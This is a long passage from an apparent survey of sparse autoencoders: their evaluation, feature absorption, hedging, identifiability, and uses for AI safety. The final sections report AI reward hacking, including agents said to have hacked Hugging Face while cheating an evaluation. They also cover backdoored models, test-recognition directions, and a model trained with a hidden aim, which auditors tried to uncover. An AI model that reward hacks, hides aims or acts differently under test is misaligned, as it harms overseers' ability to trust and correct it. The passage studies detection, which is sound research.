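Games are a compromise between synthetic data and language, because the model is trained in the usual way but the right answers are known. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) studied a model trained on the written moves of 16 million human chess games. The model makes a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the position of the pieces from its activations.

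The study used two scores. Coverage asks how well the best single latent detects each property, such as a knight on f3, and averages the results. Board reconstruction uses every latent that is at least 95% reliable as a sign of some property, and predicts the property whenever one of them fires. Shi and colleagues give the best results:

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
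| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Here the random model does far worse, so these scores do depend on what the model has learned. Chess may be an easier case for this control because a list of moves does not directly state where the pieces are. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts need not be rare the way words are.

The gap between 0.48 and 0.85 suggests that SAEs often divide a property among several latents. Suppose five latents each detect a knight on f3 without false alarms, but each fires on a different fifth of the positions. Together they detect it perfectly. Coverage looks at one latent at a time and uses the F1 score, which combines precision (here 1) and recall (0.2):

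$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.2}{1 + 0.2} \approx 0.33$$

Probes are trained with labels, so an SAE can be useful without matching them. But the probe results show that nearly all the information was there to find. The usual scores also missed real differences between SAEs. Those with 8,192 latents did better on the board tests than those with 4,096, although their reconstruction scores were indistinguishable.

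Tests need controls even when the right answers are known. At the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, SAEs still scored 0.52 on board reconstruction. The score fell to 0.01 once the researchers excluded pieces on their starting squares, because the SAEs had been getting credit for the many pieces that had not moved.

### A test that random dictionaries fail

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tested whether SAEs allow precise control of a well-understood task. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". GPT-2 small can do this, and earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads are responsible.

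To make the model act as if the names had come in the opposite order, we can take the activation from a sentence in which they do and insert it into the original run. The test is whether changing at most $k$ latents has the same effect. On this test, a dictionary with a frozen random decoder, similar to one of the controls Korznikov and colleagues used, did markedly worse than trained dictionaries.

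Sparse control is probably a better test than RAVEL because it limits more strictly how many latents may change. A large set of random directions can approximate almost any change if enough of them are combined. If only a few latents may change, each needs to line up with something the model uses. However, sparse control requires a task for which researchers can write the counterfactual sentences, and success on it still doesn't show that the latents are the model's own features.

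### Dark matter

Researchers call the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct its dark matter. Gao and colleagues had found that reconstruction error seemed to level off above zero as dictionaries grew. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted the same kind of curve to SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents. If $M$ is the number of latents, Shi and colleagues give the fitted share of unexplained variance as

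$$0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317}$$

The error is about 31% for a dictionary with 16,000 latents and 22% for one with a million, so making the dictionary 64 times larger removes less than a third of the error. On this fit, no dictionary would get below 18.6%. That floor is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone measured. It applies to one layer, one type of SAE and one level of sparsity, and a different method might not have it.

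The errors were surprisingly predictable from the original activation alone. One linear formula predicted 70 to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length, and another predicted 15 to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself, averaged over its coordinates. Larger and smaller SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens.

Missing features would explain why some of an SAE's error can be predicted linearly from the activation. If an SAE has no latent for French, its error on a French text includes the French direction multiplied by the strength of the French feature. A linear formula can estimate that strength from the activation, so it can also predict this part of the error. A larger dictionary might include a French latent and so remove this error.

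The unpredictable part of the error seems to differ from the predictable part. At a fixed number of active latents, it stayed roughly the same size in the middle layers however large the dictionary was. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part separately. The SAE for the unpredictable part produced less interpretable latents and left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part. That gap is small, so the constant size is better evidence that the two parts differ. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more accurate search hardly reduced the unpredictable error. Using SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model reduced it more, which suggests that some of it comes from structure that an SAE trained on one layer can't easily represent.

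Dark matter affects what the model does, since both parts of the error raised the model's loss in proportion to their size. Earlier work by Gurnee had found that SAE errors hurt predictions more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that the errors were unusually harmful. Engels and colleagues note that this effect disappeared when later researchers used a fairer comparison, in which they moved the activation along the difference between two real activations.

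People also use "dark matter" for other gaps, such as the influence that passes through error nodes in attribution graphs. These gaps are fractions of different quantities, so an SAE that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained could miss much more or much less than 20% of what matters for a given answer.

### Judging the latents that dominate

Most scores weight all latents equally. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that people explaining a model's behaviour will mostly encounter the few latents with the largest activations. In the SAEs they studied, which had thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of all activation.

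Ideally, a dictionary has one latent for each concept and one concept for each latent, leaves nothing out, has no dead latents, and uses only a few latents on any input. The first two requirements need new tests. One test checks whether a latent stands for one concept by giving a judge model the latent's description and three passages, on which the latent is weakly, moderately and strongly active. The judge has to rank the passages by how active the latent is on each. Random guessing would give the correct order one time in six.

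This avoids a weakness of yes-or-no tests. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and both are rare. A random sample of passages may contain neither, so the incomplete description "Socrates" would get a perfect score by correctly predicting that the latent never fires. In a synthetic check, Zhang and Wang swapped the strong and moderate activations of 80 features. Their test scored the correct description higher for all 80, while the yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

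Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is real but small, and it did not appear for Gated or JumpReLU SAEs. Dominant latents also may not matter most, because a large activation doesn't always have a large effect on the output, as the GPT-2 dictionary's 593 latents show.

Zhang and Wang also found that dominant latents had a median of 1.64 times the average number of near-copies, meaning latents with almost the same decoder direction. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", and they almost never fired together. But adding either latent's decoder direction to the activations had nearly the same effect on the model's output. An attribution graph would show one latent on some texts and the other elsewhere, so a reader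 would have no reason to suspect that they do much the same thing.

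## Are the separated units the network's own?

An SAE latent can have a clear label and a measurable effect on the output even if its boundaries result from how the SAE was trained. The training loss doesn't measure whether the dictionary matches the way the network itself divides up its activations. Because the loss favors sparse reconstructions, the dictionary can differ from the network's features even when those features are ordinary directions.

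### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

Every token for the word "short" starts with S, so a network that represents both facts has a general feature (the parent) that is active whenever the specific one (the child) is. Let the parent's direction be $u$ and the child's $v$, at right angles and both of length 1. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, consider a family of SAEs with two latents, controlled by one number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

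$$e_1 = u - \delta v, \qquad e_2 = v, \qquad d_1 = u, \qquad d_2 = v + \delta u$$

Here $e_i$ are the encoder directions and $d_i$ are the decoder directions. Suppose the parent is active alone on 30% of inputs and both features are active on 10%.

| Input | Probability | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | $u$ |
| $u + v$ | 0.1 | $1-\delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)u + v + \delta u = u + v$ |

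The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. The average total activation, which the L1 penalty acts on, is

$$0.3 + 0.1\,(2 - \delta) = 0.5 - 0.1\,\delta$$

At $\delta = 0$ each latent matches one feature and the total is 0.5. At $\delta = 1$ the total is 0.4, the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present, and the child's latent includes the parent's direction as well as its own. Training therefore favors the wrong dictionary. The second decoder direction has length $\sqrt 2$ at $\delta = 1$, but rescaling it to length 1 gives a total of 0.44, which is still lower than 0.5. A penalty on the number of active latents also favors the wrong dictionary, since the average number falls from 0.5 to 0.4 under full absorption.

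Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data with four features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) could appear only alongside another (the parent), the SAE showed absorption for that pair but still recovered the other two. Milder absorption appeared even when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time.

### The "S" latent that ignores "short"

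First letters are a convenient test in real models because the right answer is known for every word. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found one that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", even though a linear probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" was active instead.

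The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the latent activates about five times as strongly on this word, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. The researchers asked the model for the word's first letter and measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the others. Deleting the "short" latent lowered this difference far more than deleting any other latent. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the model got the letter from the part of the latent that belongs to the general feature.

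Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wide dictionaries and those with few active latents. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general latent does not activate at all and a single other latent dominates.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes the parent-and-child description. It found that no absorbing latent was a special case of the latent it replaced, and that 99.99% were "incomparable" with it, meaning that neither contained the other. If containment refers to the inputs on which each latent fires, part of this result follows from the definition, because an absorbing latent fires where the general one does not. The paper also examined 84 Indonesian verbs with the prefix *ber-* that the probe classified correctly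 and the general latent missed. Only one was a case of absorption. The model encoded the first letter of these verbs weakly, so a gap in a latent's coverage isn't always caused by the SAE.

### Matryoshka training

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the loss so that absorption no longer pays. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Every one of them has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. If $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

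$$L = \sum_{m} \|h - \hat h_m\|^2$$

In their main experiment, $m$ took five values from 2,048 to 65,536.

In the example above, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the parent's latent, and that latent keeps the direction $u$. When both features are present, it can at best reconstruct $u$ and miss $v$, for a squared error of 1. If it is inactive and the child's latent fires instead, the small dictionary reconstructs neither feature and its error rises to 2. General latents therefore tend to end up in the small dictionaries and stay active whenever their features are present.

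On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 latents active per token, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE to 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. However, it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. These drawbacks are modest, and the size of the fall is strong evidence that absorption comes from the training loss and not from the network. Another remedy for absorption, proposed in *C²R* (2026), is to penalise latents that redundantly share one feature.

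### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features instead of representing some of them properly. This problem affects the small dictionaries inside a Matryoshka SAE.

If only one latent is allowed for the same parent and child, with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, reconstruction alone favours a direction that matches neither feature. A latent that points exactly along the parent misses the child on 10% of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.1. If it points along $0.96u + 0.29v$, the error is about 0.07. If two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one takes on a negative amount of the other.

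To look for hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should then contain less of the new latents' directions. One new latent responded to links to CSS files, which control a web page's appearance. The old latent that lost the largest share of its direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. Hedging was far worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred in the largest they tested, which had 65,536.

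Narrowing a dictionary therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. Absorption adds a negative amount of the child feature to the general latent's encoder, and hedging adds a positive amount, so Chanin and colleagues made the two errors cancel by giving the smaller Matryoshka dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 at each step down in size improved several scores, but they do not expect one setting to suit every group of features.

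### Too few active latents

A dictionary of the right width can still mix features if too few of its latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. Its average squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary when also limited to 5 active latents. The trained SAE had the lower error because each of its latents also contained a little of the features that tend to occur with its own, which made up for some of the latents that could not be active.

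An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, but many others were still correct, whereas an L0 of 5 corrupted every latent. When the researchers raised the L0 from 2 to 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, but lowering it from 20 to 11 produced the correct dictionary.

These results undermine a standard way of comparing SAE designs, which is to measure their reconstruction error at a given L0. If that L0 is too low, a perfect dictionary would fail this comparison. Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the decoder directions overlap, since mixing features makes latents more alike. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probes also worked best around that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The overlap was sometimes nearly constant over a wide range of L0, so the method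 is better at ruling out a value that is much too low than at finding the best one.

A strong sparsity penalty can also remove specific latents altogether. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calls this absorption too, although here the children collapse into a shared direction instead of taking over the parent's role. Suppose $k$ related features are active, and describing each by the shared direction leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2$. Separate latents cost $k\lambda$ in penalty, while one shared latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $k\alpha^2$. The shared latent is cheaper when

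$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three active features and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. In SAEs for Pythia-160M, the geometry of word families such as fruits followed the order the formula predicts, while randomly assembled families did not show this pattern. A number the researcher chose can therefore affect whether such an SAE has a latent for apples.

### Why larger dictionaries keep splitting features

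Some splits in wide dictionaries are harmless, such as one latent for words that start with a capital "L" and another for words that start with a lowercase "l". But a split does not have to match any division in the data.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* demonstrates this with points in 100 dimensions that form two clusters. Each point is one of two opposite centres, $\mu$ or $-\mu$, plus random noise, with $\|\mu\| = 2$. One can tell which cluster a point belongs to more than 95% of the time, so the sensible dictionary has two latents, one for each centre. The researchers compared the best such dictionary with an untrained one of 1,000 latents. They drew the larger dictionary's directions at random from a scaled copy of the data and tuned only their scale. The larger dictionary had a lower total loss at every penalty strength they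 tried, and more training data would not have changed this.

A point's squared length averages 104, of which 100 comes from noise. Two latents along the line between the centres can account for at most 5 of the 104. A thousand directions can also capture some of the noise, because a few of them will happen to point roughly towards any given point. This lowers the loss, although the extra latents provide no information about the clusters.

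The example shows that a split isn't necessarily real just because it lowers the loss. It doesn't show that most splits are meaningless, since activations in language models surely contain more structure than this noise.

### Stitching dictionaries together

If SAEs find the network's own units, a larger dictionary should contain the latents of a smaller one plus some that the smaller one missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this on GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. It calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

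The first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice. Latents whose cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the next smaller one, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure".

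Many of the remaining latents were finer versions of existing ones, and some resembled several latents from a smaller dictionary at once. This suggested that large dictionaries also combine features. For example, an SAE with a latent for blue squares can activate that one latent instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, to take such combinations apart, using the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents as its training data. The meta-SAE represented each direction with about four of its own 2,304 latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

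The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists may lie in the remainder. The meta-SAE also favors sparse combinations, as any SAE does, so there is no more reason to think its parts are atomic than to think the large dictionary's units are. The results are stronger evidence against those units than for any replacement. By contrast, the number of live components that parameter decomposition found in a small language model barely changed with the number available.

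### Agreement between random starts

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random initialization. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7, a fairly loose standard that allows an angle of 45 degrees between the two. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents reappeared either in almost every run or in almost none, and the second group was smaller.

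The unstable latents mattered less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words. Deleting stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones.

The individual directions of unstable latents differed from run to run, but they were concentrated in a similar part of the activation space, so these latents were not just noise. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked almost as well in another. If activations in some plane are spread evenly in every direction, any pair of axes describes them equally well, so two runs can find the same plane but end up with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data, where SAEs recovered the right subspace but not the features within it.

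Some agreement between runs is unsurprising, though, because the shared region is large. By their measure, the unstable directions fill roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length in that region.

Pooling several runs and keeping the latents that reappear most often gives a more stable dictionary. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. But a stable latent isn't necessarily the network's own. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the random starting point, so every run may learn the same "S" latent that fails to fire on "short". Matryoshka training doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't guarantee the same latents across runs or levels of sparsity, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

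### Circles and curves

Some disagreement may be unavoidable because a feature can need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and likewise the months of the year. If Monday is day 0, day $t$ lies at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi t}{7}\right)$$

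Moving forward two days is then a rotation by two sevenths of a circle, which also takes Saturday to Monday.

An SAE can describe this circle exactly in several ways. It can use seven latents, one for each day, with only one active at a time. It can also use four latents pointing up, down, left and right, with up to two active. Tuesday, for example, is 0.62 of "right" plus 0.78 of "up". Turning all four by the same angle gives another exact dictionary, whose latents have no natural labels. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Bhalla and colleagues (2026) for the point that a multidimensional concept can have many valid SAE dictionaries, so different runs will produce different ones.

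Quantities can lie on open curves. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in the current line to help determine where to break it. They found that the possible counts form a curve in a few dimensions. Individual latents cover ranges of counts, so a list of them describes the curve in pieces, but the model's calculation is easier to understand from the whole curve.

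Prieto and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation for circles. A network might have twelve ordinary month features, each with its own direction, and arrange them in a circle because the months are correlated. Suppose that texts mentioning one month often mention its neighbours, and that this tendency fades smoothly with distance round the year. Apart from whether any month appears, the strongest patterns in such data are a cosine wave and a sine wave with a period of one year. If a network has only two dimensions for the remaining differences between months, and reads them linearly, it does best to keep these two waves, which place the months on a circle.

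Neighbouring months then have directions that overlap by $\cos 30^\circ \approx 0.87$. In the toy model of superposition, where features are independent, this much overlap would cause harmful interference. Here it often helps, because if March is active, April is likely to be active too.

A circle in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the network treats the week or the year as one two-dimensional feature. Interventions give stronger evidence. Engels and colleagues found that moving a model's activations to a different point on the circle changed its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Both accounts could be right, since a network might first form the circle because of correlations and then learn to calculate with it.

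### What identifiability theorems require

Identifiability theorems state when data leave only one possible answer. The best-known one, by Donoho and Elad (2003), assumes that we already know the dictionary. If $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two of its directions, a description of an activation vector with $k$ active directions is the sparsest possible, and the only one that sparse, whenever

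$$k < \frac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right)$$

For the earlier example of 40,960 random directions in 4,096 dimensions ($\mu \approx 0.1$), this guarantees uniqueness for up to 5 active features. Even the smallest overlap that the Welch bound allows would raise the limit only to 33, and SAEs for language models often use more latents than that on each token. Sparse recovery usually works well beyond this worst-case limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness for a typical SAE.

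Researchers also have to find the dictionary itself, which is harder. Some of the theorems Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list guarantee exact recovery when there are only as many directions as dimensions, which excludes superposition. For larger dictionaries, a result by Wu and Yu (2018) allows on the order of $1/\mu^2$ active features, or about 100 if $\mu = 0.1$. But this result is local. It shows only that the true dictionary beats others close to it, so training might end at a different one.

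Such theorems also need features that occur in sufficiently varied combinations. A parent and child violate this requirement because the child never appears alone. The dictionaries $\{u, v\}$ and $\{u, u+v\}$ both reproduce every activation exactly, and the second is sparser even though it is wrong. More data of the same kind would not help. Identifying the correct dictionary would require inputs that separate the two features, or evidence from outside the activations, such as how later layers use them.

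### Does it matter if the units are not unique?

Several dictionaries can be equally useful for the same purpose. *Towards Principled Evaluations* considers ways to represent the names in sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop". A dictionary could have one latent for each name. It could instead have a strong latent for each gender and a weak correction for each name. Or each latent could stand for a pair of names, with every name in two pairs, so that two active latents together identify the name. The directions in these dictionaries might have little in common, but all three would let researchers replace one name with another by changing a few latents.

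A dictionary can be accurate without being useful in this way. If it had a separate latent for each combination of both names and their order, researchers would have to replace the whole description to change one name. A useful dictionary lets them change or predict one thing at a time, so Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

This is a reasonable policy for editing a model or exploring what it represents, because neither task requires the description to be the only correct one. It is less satisfactory for claims about the whole network. The number of features depends on the dictionary's size, and a circuit diagram can change when two latents are merged. A missing latent is especially hard to interpret. It may mean that the network lacks the feature, or only that the SAE has absorbed it, hedged it into others or spread it over several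 directions.

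## Does separating features make AI systems safer?

A description of a network can be useful even if it is neither complete nor unique, so we can also judge these methods by what people do with them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hoped for something like a "brain scan" that would reveal most kinds of problem in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems they found, and scan it again to see whether the training had worked. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei said he would bet on a reliable scan for very advanced models within 5 to 10 years.

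Amodei wanted to look inside models because their behaviour can mislead. For example, a deceptive model may lie when asked about its aims. Prompts, probes and careful reading of a model's answers need few resources and can already do some of what he hoped for, so separating features makes AI safer only to the extent that it adds to what these methods can do.

### Detecting harmful text

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting harmful requests. A linear probe on the ordinary activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of request it had not been trained on, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). Probes using a few SAE latents fitted the training examples well but did worse on the new kinds of request. This was disappointing because a probe built from meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the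 training set.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested the same hope on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. The researchers built sparse probes from 16 or 128 SAE latents and compared them with five ordinary methods, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

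The main comparison simulates choosing among several methods without seeing the test answers. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data held out from training, then measured it on the test set. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. Adding an option can make the result worse. Suppose an ordinary probe has an AUC of 0.90 on both sets, while an SAE probe happens to reach 0.91 in validation but only 0.88 on the test. The SAE probe would be chosen, lowering the final result from 0.90 to 0.88.

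With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers expected SAEs to help more when the data were poor, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or randomly mislabeled up to half of the examples. SAEs brought no meaningful improvement on average under any of these conditions.

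SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language. A probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight latents, including one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on the altered examples by 0.024, so reading the latents' labels helped to improve the probe slightly.

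*takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a forum discussion of these results, includes two points in favour of SAEs. The results matter little to anyone who uses SAEs only to discover features. Using one layer for every task may also have been unfair to SAEs, because a model might represent a concept with a few latents at one layer and spread it over many at another. Spreading it out would harm a probe limited to a few latents much more than one that reads the whole activation.

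Most of these tests also used only the last token. Other researchers had reported good results for SAE probes that combine latents from every token, which helps when the important word comes early in a long text. When the researchers gave ordinary probes a learned weighting over all the tokens, they found that much of the apparent advantage of combined SAE latents had come from comparing them with weaker probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that the good and bad results need not conflict, since the studies also chose different latents and classifiers.

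Newer dictionaries have not changed the overall results much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a design that beat the available alternatives on SAEBench's probing tasks at both layers tested, but had only a marginal advantage on the 113 datasets.

All these probes need labelled examples, which may not exist for a new danger. Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that could detect harmful text without labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using each neuron's description, the passages that activate it most and what the J-lens shows it adds to the output. The chosen neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Reading neurons may therefore be most useful before anyone has collected labels.

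### Watching a model while it works

A probe can improve safety without separating any of a layer's other features. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it in real time. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. The paper treats as an extreme case a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation.

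A monitor for a widely used model needs a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves cheating, and a probe catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of honest sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions, it will flag about 101, and on average fewer than one of those will involve cheating. The probe could still be worth running, because a slower and more accurate check would have to examine only about 101 sessions instead of 10,000.

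For this purpose, the signal only has to keep appearing alongside the cheating, not cause it. The two could stop occurring together in a later model, or if developers trained a model to avoid setting off the probe.

### Steering

Once a problem in a model has been detected, it still has to be corrected, and one way to try is to change the strength of a feature. In 2024, Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. The demonstration did not show that this method was better than other ways of producing the same behavior.

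*AxBench*, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each method has to bring a given concept into the model's answers. A language model then grades every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the user's instruction and whether it reads fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the grades $a$, $b$ and $c$:

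$$\frac{3}{\frac1a + \frac1b + \frac1c}$$

An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but if any grade is zero, the whole score is zero. A method therefore gets no credit if it steers so hard toward a concept, such as bridges, that the answer becomes nonsense.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive with either, and they also did worse than a difference of means at detecting concepts.

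*Steering LLMs?* (2026) partly rebuts this, reporting that SAEs can steer about as well as LoRA if researchers select and label the latents properly. Selection matters because a latent's label usually describes the texts that activate it, which may not match its effect on the output. For example, a latent might fire on the word "bridge" but make the model more likely to write "river", so adding its direction would not make the model write about bridges. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs steer well once researchers choose latents by their effect on the output.

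So the poor result in AxBench was at least partly due to how people picked latents. But the rebuttal covers only steering, not the results on the 113 detection tasks. Matching LoRA also doesn't make SAEs the obvious choice, because AxBench ranked prompting above fine-tuning. Neurons need no dictionary, and Shone and Dunlap found that adding neurons' output vectors steers a model about as well as trained methods do.

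Prompting is a poor substitute for some safety experiments, though. Researchers subtracted the direction for recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to see how the model would act if it did not treat the situation as a possible test. A prompt telling the model to ignore that possibility would introduce the idea of a test, which they wanted to remove.

A direction that reveals a problem may not help correct it. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Anthropic had reported that simple probes could catch models with backdoors. Harabor and colleagues built a probe direction from the same six questions Anthropic had used, but steering 16 models along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone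 checking a suspicious model would not know the trigger. They also found that steering can damage a model's written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests miss.

### Removing a cue or a body of knowledge

Marks and colleagues used their sparse feature circuits for a more selective correction, which they call SHIFT. They started with a biased classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, like the one in SAEBench's test of spurious correlation removal. The circuit behind its decisions contained few enough SAE latents for a person to inspect them and mark those that seemed to be about gender. The researchers switched off the marked latents. After some retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data.

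SHIFT is one of the better arguments for separating features, because it didn't need examples of female professors or male nurses, which a standard correction would have required. "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" cites it as one of the few positive results for SAEs, but adds that each of these studies examines a single example and that the baselines vary in rigour. The method also depends on labels. If a latent for nursing had absorbed part of the gender feature, a person reading the labels would probably have left that latent in place.

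Removing a whole body of knowledge has proved harder. The same paper reports that Farrell and colleagues tried in 2024 to make a model unlearn knowledge about bioweapons by holding related SAE latents at fixed values, but this was less effective than existing methods.

The existing methods have problems too, since most of those that Shone and Dunlap tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that, of 23 models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity material, 14 still gave the right answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before. A low score on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge has gone.

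The researchers could have discovered this without examining any neurons, just by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the full answers. Examining the neurons helped to explain how the different methods had lowered the scores. For a developer deciding whether to trust an unlearned model, the better test mattered more than the explanation.

### The blind auditing game

An auditor who examines a finished model usually doesn't know what to look for. In 2025 Anthropic tested auditors in this situation with a game. One team trained a flaw into a model, and other teams had to discover what it was. The flaw was the hidden aim, described earlier, of exploiting supposed biases in reward models.

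Three of the four teams discovered the aim. All three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. Amodei notes that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively, but the teams also attacked the model with unusual prompts and searched its training data.

The game is good evidence that outsiders can find a hidden aim if they have enough access, but much weaker evidence that SAEs help them find it. The successful teams had several advantages over the fourth, and the teams may have differed in skill, so the four results don't show how much the SAE contributed. In the later test with AI agents, an SAE did not reliably help to find the same aim.

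### Comparing a model with its earlier self

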